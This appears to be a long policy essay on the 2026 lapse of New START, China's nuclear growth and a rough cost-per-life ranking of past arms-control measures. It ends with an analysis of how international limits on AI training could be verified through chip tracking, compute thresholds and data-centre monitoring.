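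Secretary of State Marco Rubio writes in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia had flouted the treaty for years. Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar charge in a letter to Rubio. The charge is sound on inspections and data but much weaker on the limits themselves. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

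The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that the United States had rejected the offer.

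### The administration's case

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the treaty's limits were "no longer relevant" (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). The treaty covered almost all of the deployed American arsenal, but not Russia's tactical weapons, Russia's new cruise missile and torpedo, or any Chinese weapons. Rubio argues that a deal with Russia alone would leave the United States less safe, because it could soon face two rivals with nuclear arsenals the size of its own.

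DiNanno is right about which weapons the treaty left out, but ending it limited none of them. Ending the treaty also freed Russia to add warheads to its existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, or roughly 1,000 warheads. It could arm bombers within days, but submarines could take months and land-based missiles several years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead if both countries began adding warheads.

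China refused to join negotiations, saying the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia says any treaty that includes China should also include Britain and France. On 6 February the Kremlin said American and Russian negotiators had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests as Obama’s Kremlin pact*). The talks had still not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

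### China's build-up and the rise in usable warheads

Rubio says China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, which would mean it has about tripled. SIPRI estimates that it has nearly doubled, from 320 in 2020 to about 620. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north. SIPRI thinks it could have as many long-range land-based missiles as Russia or the United States by around 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

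DiNanno says China took advantage of American and Russian restraint. Perkovich thinks China is building more missiles partly so that enough would survive an American first strike. Both could be true, but if China mainly wants enough weapons to retaliate, an American build-up could lead it to build even more.

The number of usable warheads in the world rose about 5 percent, from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 at the start of 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow and Ban Treaty Gains* (2026). Much of the rise of 141 in the last year may reflect better information rather than an acceleration. Kristensen and colleagues raised their figure for Russia largely because the US military had published its own estimate, and SIPRI thinks the Russian and American stockpiles were fairly stable in 2025.

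The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling because countries are dismantling retired ones, but SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. France announced in March 2026 that it would build more warheads and stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at the first summit of the three countries' leaders, held in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits. Putin acknowledged that the summit declaration's goals were not ambitious, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day one of his deputy foreign ministers said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear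 talks, whether between two of the countries or all three, Kommersant reported.

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's head, calls the summit a missed opportunity. He points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. China would have an obvious reason to refuse, because a freeze would leave it far behind, as the American proposal of 1964 would have left the Soviet Union.

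Trump said that limiting nuclear weapons was "a very hard thing" for a president to do, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). He told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. That would cut the American stockpile by more than half, to about 1,700 warheads, which is still almost three times as many as China has. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, but one speech is weak evidence.

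### What ended each agreement

| Agreement | Violation | New technology | Powers outside the deal | Domestic politics | Probably decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 2002 | None at the time | Better interceptors | North Korea, Iran | Republican support for missile defence | Domestic politics |
| INF, 2019 | Russia's 9M729 | Little role | China's missiles | Trump readier to leave than Obama | Violation |
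| Open Skies, 2020 | Russian limits on flights | Better satellites | None | Trump administration's scepticism | Domestic politics |
| New START inspections, 2022–23 | Russia's refusal and suspension | Drones, in Putin's account | Ukraine and its Western supporters | Little known about Russia's | Violation, because of the war |
| New START limits, 2026 | No large breach known | New Russian weapons | China | Republican opposition to the treaty | China and domestic politics |

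The last row is the hardest to judge. China's growth explains why Washington did not want to bind itself to New START's limits for another decade, but not fully why it turned down a one-year freeze, which would have left time to plan for a larger force. In January 2026 Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China. A month later Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

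Perkovich offers a more cynical explanation. He writes that American governments have urged China to negotiate on terms they knew it would reject, because making the offer helped win support for new weapons. Rubio answers that past treaties also took years to negotiate and that the difficulty is no reason to settle for less. A specific American offer to China would make it easier to tell which of them is right.

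### How much survived

One view of this record is that arms control lasts only as long as both governments want it. The strongest evidence for this is the INF Treaty. Russia has since used a type of missile in war that the treaty banned, and DiNanno says new American missiles with the formerly banned ranges are near deployment. Inspections and data exchanges also ended quickly once Russia decided they no longer served its interests.

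Another view is that much of a reduction in weapons can outlast the treaty that recorded it. When the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, but Russia and the United States both kept reducing their arsenals, and the American stockpile halved by 2009. The world total has fallen by about 58,000 warheads since 1986, and the rise in usable warheads since 2017 is less than 1 percent of that fall.

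The cuts may have lasted partly because weapons are expensive to replace. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is years late, and the American modernisation programme also faces delays and rising costs. But cost does not explain why neither country seems to have put stored warheads back on its missiles and bombers, since that would be much cheaper than building new weapons. In February Russia's foreign minister said it would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did, and by late September there was no sign that either had exceeded them. Both governments apparently still see some value in the limits, though relations are far worse than when they signed the treaty.

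When a treaty ends, some of its effects last longer than others. A government needs years to replace the weapons it has destroyed, but it can redeploy stored warheads much sooner and stop sharing information immediately. Russia has published no figures for its deployed warheads since September 2022, so outsiders might not notice if it deployed a few dozen more.

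## How much risk reduction each measure bought for its cost

START I took nine years to negotiate and was in force for 15. The hotline took about six weeks to negotiate and is still in place after 63 years. One way to compare such different measures is to divide the harm each one prevented by the effort it took:

benefit per unit of effort = [fall in (p × D) × T × s] / E

Here p is the yearly chance of a nuclear war and D is the number of people it would kill, so p × D is the expected number of deaths a year. T is the number of years the fall lasted, s is the share of the fall that would not have happened without the measure, and E is the effort.

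Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but governments make similar guesses whenever they choose a policy. In an account of the Cuban missile crisis quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves favoured whatever kept the risk of a nuclear catastrophe lowest.

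### Time, money and political capital

Effort includes negotiating time, money and political capital, meaning a leader's limited ability to win support from legislators, generals and allies. A measure can require little of one and a lot of another, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

| Measure | Talks | Length | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | May to June 1963 | 6 weeks | Leased lines and terminals |
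| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 to August 1963 | Nearly 5 years | Each side's own monitoring |
| NPT | August 1965 to July 1968 | Nearly 3 years | IAEA safeguards, roughly €150 million a year |
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2½ years | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years, with a break of about 16 months | Inspections until 2001 |
| START I | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9 years, with a break of about 15 months | Inspections until 2009 |
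| Pledges of 1991 | None before Bush's speech | 3 weeks of American planning | Moving and dismantling weapons |
| CTBT | January 1994 to September 1996 | 2 years and 8 months | CTBTO, $139 million a year |

Long talks let both sides keep building weapons while they negotiate, which matters more than the negotiators' salaries. Soviet strategic warheads did not peak until 1989, seven years into the START negotiations. A delegation of 100 people, at $200,000 each a year, would cost $180 million over nine years, about as much as the CTBTO spends in 15 months.

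The CTBTO's *The Organization* puts the test-ban body's 2026 budget at $139.31 million, which pays for the monitoring network and more than 300 staff. The figure for IAEA safeguards is less exact. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's dues. Total dues were therefore around €380 million, and safeguards usually take about two-fifths of the regular budget.

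These sums are tiny compared with the harm a nuclear war would do. American agencies generally consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs less than about $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the CTBTO needs to save 14 lives a year on average. If a war would kill 360 million people, the CTBTO would have to cut the yearly chance of war by about 1 in 26 million. It is harder to show that this is the best use of the money, because the most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. To match them, the CTBTO would have to cut the yearly chance of war by about 1 in 13,000.

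The hotline probably cost much less to run, and the two governments shared the bill. The 1963 memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the Soviet Union to pay for the test equipment and blank tape it received from the United States. When the two sides added fax machines in the 1980s, Congress's *Public Law 99-85* (1985) let the Pentagon supply the Soviet Union's equipment at cost.

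Political capital is often the scarcest of the three, and even the hotline required some. Thacher's *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (1990) describes State Department officials who feared that the president would talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who warned of Russian tricks.

Treaties need much more political support, because the US Senate must approve them by a two-thirds majority. To win support for the Partial Test Ban, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. For New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. That ten-year total is about 600 times the CTBTO's yearly budget, although the government would have spent much of the money anyway. Winning approval for a treaty can therefore involve new weapons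 work, which may cancel some of the treaty's benefit.

### What experts expect from new measures

The largest survey of expert opinion on these questions is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). It asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent.

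In a second survey, participants estimated how much each of six policies would reduce that risk. They also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without a $500 million nonprofit campaign for it. Multiplying the cut in risk by the increase in the chance of adoption gives a rough estimate of how much each campaign would reduce the risk.

| Policy | Cut in risk if adopted (experts / superforecasters) | Increase in chance of adoption from $500 million, in percentage points | Expected cut in risk from the money |
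|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear states | 25% / 15% | 10 / 8 | 2.5% / 1.2% |
| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear states | 20% / 10% | 15 / 3 | 3.0% / 0.3% |
| Risk rules for AI in nuclear command systems | 20% / 7% | 10 / 3 | 2.0% / 0.2% |
| CTBT ratified by all nuclear states | 10% / 5% | 3.5 / 2 | 0.4% / 0.1% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% / 3% | 10 / 1 | 1.0% / under 0.1% |
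| Ban on making fissile material for weapons | 9% / 3% | 1.5 / 4 | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Both groups rated crisis communications and fail-safe reviews well above the two treaties. Participants who doubted crisis communications pointed out that some states already ignore the hotlines they have. Those who doubted fail-safe reviews thought accidents were a small part of the danger.

A smaller group of 25 experts considered a successor to New START. Their median estimates were a 20 percent reduction in risk, the same as for fail-safe reviews, and a 20 percent chance of adoption. Williams and colleagues had asked participants to count only what a policy would cause, so the estimated reduction is meant to exclude the effect of the better relations between governments that would make such a treaty possible.

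These estimates are informed opinions about policies that mostly do not exist yet. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and the more experienced experts expected less from the policies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts think stronger arsenals would make war less likely. They also caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because a war that kills 10 million people counts the same in their survey as one that kills billions. The last column of the table has the same weakness, and is better for seeing large gaps between policies than for choosing between the top two.

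### A worked comparison

We can apply the same approach to three past measures, using low, middle and high guesses. The yearly chances of war below are the superforecasters' estimate, the experts' estimate and the 0.9 percent that Barrett's team calculated for a war started by a false alarm. The middle death toll counts only direct deaths in a large war, while the high one adds deaths from famine.

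| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| Deaths in the war | 50 million | 360 million | 5 billion |
| Hotline: cut in the chance of war | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Hotline: share credited | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| START I: cut in expected deaths | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| START I: share credited | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Atmospheric test ban: deaths from each further year of testing | 10,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 |
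| Atmospheric test ban: years testing would have continued | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Under the middle guesses, expected deaths without the hotline are 900,000 a year. A 10 percent cut saves 90,000 lives a year, or 5.7 million over 63 years, and half of that is about 2.8 million.

The test-ban figures start from the estimate that ten more years of testing would have caused just under 300,000 cancer deaths. The low figure treats small doses of radiation as a third as harmful as radiation agencies assume, and the high figure counts deaths from carbon-14 over 10,000 years. Both use a guess about how long testing would have continued without the ban, in place of a share of the benefit credited to it.

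| Expected lives saved | Low | Middle | High | Middle figure per year of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 63 years | 4,000 | 2.8 million | 710 million | 23 million |
| START I, 15 years | 400 | 400,000 | 110 million | 45,000 |
| Atmospheric test ban | 30,000 | 300,000 | 2.6 million | 60,000 |

The high estimate for the hotline is about 180,000 times the low one. Four factors multiply to produce that gap: 100 from the number of deaths in a war, 25 from the guessed cut in the chance of war, 18 from the yearly chance of war and 4 from the share credited. So the dispute over soot and famine affects the estimate more than anything known about the hotline itself.

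That dispute doesn't affect how the hotline compares with START I, because deaths and the yearly chance of war affect both results equally. The comparison depends on how much each measure reduced the danger and how much credit it deserves, and both are guesses. For the test ban, the high estimate is less than 90 times the low one. Researchers have measured fallout and estimated the doses people received, so the main guess is how long testing would have continued without the ban.

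The test ban saves the most lives in the low column and the fewest in the high column, but the hotline saves the most lives per year of talks in all three. With the middle guesses, the hotline would still save the most per year of talks even if it had cut the chance of war by only 0.1 percent.

The hotline plausibly had some effect. Its first teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter of October 1962 would have arrived in about 45 minutes, plus time for translation. Thacher goes further and concludes that crisis communications were a deterrent to war, but his evidence is thin because the full record of the hotline's use was secret. He is more convincing when he notes that both governments kept improving the line despite political tensions, which suggests they valued it.

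### Measures that depend on one another

One objection to any such ranking is that measures work together, so crediting each one separately is misleading. Suppose a ban works only with inspections, and together they prevent ten deaths. If either were missing, all ten people would die. Crediting each measure with the lives that would be lost without it gives a total of 20 lives saved, when only ten people were in danger.

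Arms control has many such links. The hotline's satellite circuits came out of the SALT talks. The INF Treaty gave the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers much of their work, and the centres used the same satellite paths as the hotline. The NPT would be much weaker without IAEA safeguards. START I may have made the 1991 pledges safe to offer.

The 2024 survey suggests that measures can also overlap. If the six policies reduced risk independently, the experts' median estimates for each would imply a combined reduction of about 65 percent, but their median estimate for all six together was only 50 percent. The same calculation gives 36 percent for superforecasters, whose median estimate for all six was higher, at 42 percent. Combining medians is imprecise, so the superforecasters may not have thought that the policies strengthen one another.

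The objection is convincing for the NPT and its safeguards, which should be judged together. It matters less for the hotline, which worked in 1967 before any limits on arsenals existed, or for fail-safe reviews, which a government can carry out alone.

### Good timing

Easy measures may also look easier than they were because governments tried them when conditions were good. The hotline took six weeks of talks, but American negotiators had first proposed a direct link in April 1962, 14 months before the agreement. The Soviet Union would discuss it only as part of general disarmament, and little happened until the Cuban missile crisis. The 1991 pledges needed only weeks of planning, but they followed six years of Gorbachev's reforms and a failed coup. START I took nine years, which included some of the worst US-Soviet relations of the Cold War.

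Improvements to the hotline took longer when relations were bad. In 1983 President Reagan proposed adding fax machines to it, creating a separate link between the two militaries, and giving each government a faster connection to its embassy in the other's capital. The Soviet Union agreed to the fax machines after about a year of talks, and Reagan called the agreement "a modest but positive step" (Reagan Library, 1984). The Soviet Union would not discuss the other two proposals. Thacher mentions a suggestion that Moscow did not want to seem to be easing tensions while the United States was deploying new missiles in Europe.

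This objection reduces the hotline's advantage but probably does not remove it. Even at 14 months, the hotline's middle estimate is about 2.4 million lives per year of talks, roughly 40 times the figure for the test ban. We can also compare negotiations from the same period, which took place under similar conditions. The two governments agreed on the fax machines in July 1984, when Soviet negotiators had still not returned to the INF talks they walked out of in November 1983. In the summer of 1963, the governments agreed on a hotline and a ban on atmospheric tests but could not agree on a complete test ban.

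### A rough ranking

The NPT is harder to assess because its effect on the number of nuclear states is uncertain. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought the risk of catastrophe would rise by about 30 percent if a country other than Iran acquired nuclear weapons, and by 50 percent if Iran did. Superforecasters put both increases at about 20 percent. On these estimates, preventing one new nuclear state would make the risk 17 to 33 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, about the same reduction as participants expected from the crisis network. The answers may partly reflect the conditions in which another country would get the bomb, not just the effect of its getting it. Even so, if the NPT prevented just one new nuclear state, it looks well worth the heavy political burden and the yearly bill for safeguards.

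| Measure | Benefit for effort | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines, launch notices, fail-safe reviews | Probably highest | Evidence that leaders ignore them in the worst crises |
| Pledges of 1991 | High | Russia would have withdrawn the weapons anyway, or kept many of them |
| NPT with safeguards | High | The treaty prevented no new nuclear states |
| Atmospheric test ban | High, and the best supported | Testing would soon have moved underground anyway |
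| INF Treaty | Moderate | Short warning times were a larger danger than they seem |
| START I | Moderate | Its inspections made other cuts possible |
| CTBT | Moderate | Countries would have resumed testing without it |
| SALT I | Low | Predictability mattered more than the number of warheads |

The gap between the first and last rows is more reliable than the order of the rows in between. The ranking also compares the average benefit of each measure, but a government choosing its next step needs to know how much one more measure would add. Washington and Moscow gained a lot from their first direct communications line, and a second would add much less. Washington and Beijing still have easy steps available, but Washington and Moscow have already taken many of theirs, and most of what they have left to negotiate is harder.

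## Whether limits on AI could be checked and enforced like nuclear limits

Treaties limited missile silos long before they limited warheads, because satellites could count silos. Limits on AI would also need something to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material.

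Chips are a sensible thing to monitor because they are easier to track than the other things an AI developer needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data and algorithms take up very little space, while large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Missile silo | Data centre | Test explosion | Training run |
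|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside? | Rarely, though making it leaves traces | No | Yes | If large | Above about 500 tonnes of TNT | No |
| Countable? | By weight, with errors | Yes | Yes | If large | Yes | Only from records or sensors |
| Separate from civilian use? | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copyable once made? | No | No | No | No | No | The resulting model is |
| Who holds it? | Governments and power companies | Mostly companies | Governments | Mostly companies | Governments | Mostly companies |

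AI chips, mainly GPUs, are in some ways easier to account for than fissile material. Inspectors often have to measure plutonium, but a chip is a single object that can carry a serial number. New chips are also easier to follow from the factory, because so few companies are involved in making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the memory that goes with them.

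Civilian use is a bigger difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. The same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe found that nuclear plants are much more isolated from the rest of the economy than data centres are.

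Other countries can detect the shock from a nuclear test, even though the test is over in an instant. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors have time to catch it in progress, but from outside it looks much like any other heavy use of the same computers.

The most important difference is that a trained model is easy to copy and hide, while inspectors can watch workers destroy a missile. The leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may never be able to prove to each other that they have deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. Limits on AI therefore have to work before or during training, while a missile treaty can work years after the missiles are built.

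### Declaring large training runs

The main proposal is that developers declare any training run above a certain size and let inspectors monitor it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a version for the United States and China. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records in a form that reveals tampering. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something did not match.

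The threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would therefore ban runs a hundredth the size of the largest so far.

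Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100,000. The 2015 Iran deal was meant to give other governments at least a year to respond, but an AI agreement might give them only a month.

Inspectors could check a site's declarations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, subtracting the declared computation, and investigating any large gap. If 1 percent of the computation at a site with 100,000 chips remained unexplained, the gap would equal the output of 1,000 chips running constantly, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage of unexplained material can be a large amount.

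If inspectors found an illegal training run in time, the host government could stop it by cutting the power, without any need for bombing. But if the host government was behind the run, other governments would face much the same choices they faced with Iran and North Korea.

### Evidence from meters, networks and chips

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

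One of the newest experiments used a chip's power use to detect forbidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Earlier systems had learned from examples of forbidden training and did worse against some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson's system learned only from permitted work and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways.

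This is an impressive result for a sensor that doesn't interact with the operator's software. But the experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the method fails if the recording of permitted work is incomplete or deliberately misleading. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to combine signals from many chips, which Kimpson did not test.

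*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network recorder that would log the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This would show whether the declaration was complete, but somebody would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

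In hardware attestation, a chip produces a report of what it is running and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, so that outsiders can check the report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. If the cryptography becomes outdated, the owner may have to replace the chip. Each government would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a weakness in the design, which would be hard for China if the designer were American.

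Baker and colleagues think the six sources could eventually give governments confidence in one another's compliance, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Even perfect monitoring of this kind would measure the amount and type of computing, not how dangerous the resulting model is. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. Experts have no comparable way to measure in advance what harm an AI system might do.

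### Hidden data centres

Monitors at declared sites can't detect models that a government trains elsewhere, just as inspectors in Iraq missed the buildings it had not declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear plants: Iraq after the Gulf War, Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the last three, the investigation began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

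Proposals for limiting AI may be repeating the IAEA's early mistake of focusing on known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more emphasis on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones, which they think is the part most likely to fail.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out even a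 site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Records can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI, which collects data on the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could probably trace more. But 10,000 chips are only about one in 2,000 of the total, so records could miss a group that size.

### Exports and smuggling

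In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times since. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* compares such controls with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2025 AI Frontiers cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

Exports of AI chips are easier to control than nuclear exports in one way and harder in others. Ordinary factories could make centrifuge parts for Khan's network, but they can't make advanced AI chips, so governments have more control over the total supply of chips than they had over centrifuges. But a smuggled chip is a finished product, whereas Pakistan needed years to assemble its parts into a working enrichment plant. The chip is also one of millions that companies sell legally.

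Chip controls could also encourage China to build its own chip industry, as nuclear restrictions sometimes did elsewhere. AI Frontiers therefore describes export controls as a way to gain time. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated in the coming years, and Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Both views could be right, since a treaty might need to last longer than the chipmaking lead it depends on.

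Smuggling would also make a later agreement harder to check. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no sales records, so inspectors would not know to look for them. A government that had bought them illegally might not want to declare them either, unless the agreement included an amnesty.

Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if they could check how foreign buyers used the chips. This would resemble the NPT's bargain.

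### What earlier inspection systems suggest

Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying limits on the largest training runs. The strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures when he reviewed them in 2023, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. START I's inspections, for example, followed those of the INF Treaty. He concludes that governments should develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with a limited system they can easily expand.

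The optimism needs some qualification because Baker assessed how well inspections detected violations while inspectors had access. Russia and Iran later reduced or ended that access, and better instruments would not have prevented this.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) also examined the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet Union's secret programme. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of another member, which may not refuse, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

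The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, may be a useful case for AI. Its members decide by consensus, and some accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. An AI agreement with the same rule could be stuck with an outdated threshold if one member refused to lower it. Similarly, Baker found that IAEA changes that needed only a majority vote came years sooner than changes that national parliaments had to approve.

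### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring could make governments less willing to accept it. AI worsens the old trade-off between transparency and security because it can extract more secrets from the same records. Records of when chips are busy or break down might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could find in data it hands over today.

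A government worried about spying discloses less, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then present every remaining way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible. To satisfy them, negotiators ask for more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

This argument is plausible but untested, because there is no such agreement on AI. The factory scanner used under the INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes avoid the problem. Daley wants AI monitors to reveal similarly little, and the inspected side to be able to check what they recorded. Kimpson's probe partly achieves this because it measures only electric current, though the current could still show how busy a laboratory is.

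Daley also recommends that governments and companies test monitoring equipment together before negotiating positions harden, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. AI would need much faster rounds of testing, because the technology would otherwise change before a round finished.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a modern weapon still needs several. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

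That figure reflects what users pay to run models. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly developers learned to match capabilities that others had already reached. MIRI, where Barnett works, is a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI.

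Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and governments ban all runs above 10^25. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer could legally reach the same capability after one year. After two years the run would need only 10^24 FLOP, and 100 chips could finish it in 290 days, the time 10,000 chips need today. The developer could then house the chips in a shipping container instead of a large building that satellites can find.

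| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until the capability is legal | Chips needed after two years | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1,100 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 100 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3 | 1.1 years |

If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell tenfold each year, the IAEA would have to lower its 8-kilogram standard to 80 grams within two years. No large plutonium plant could measure its material that precisely.

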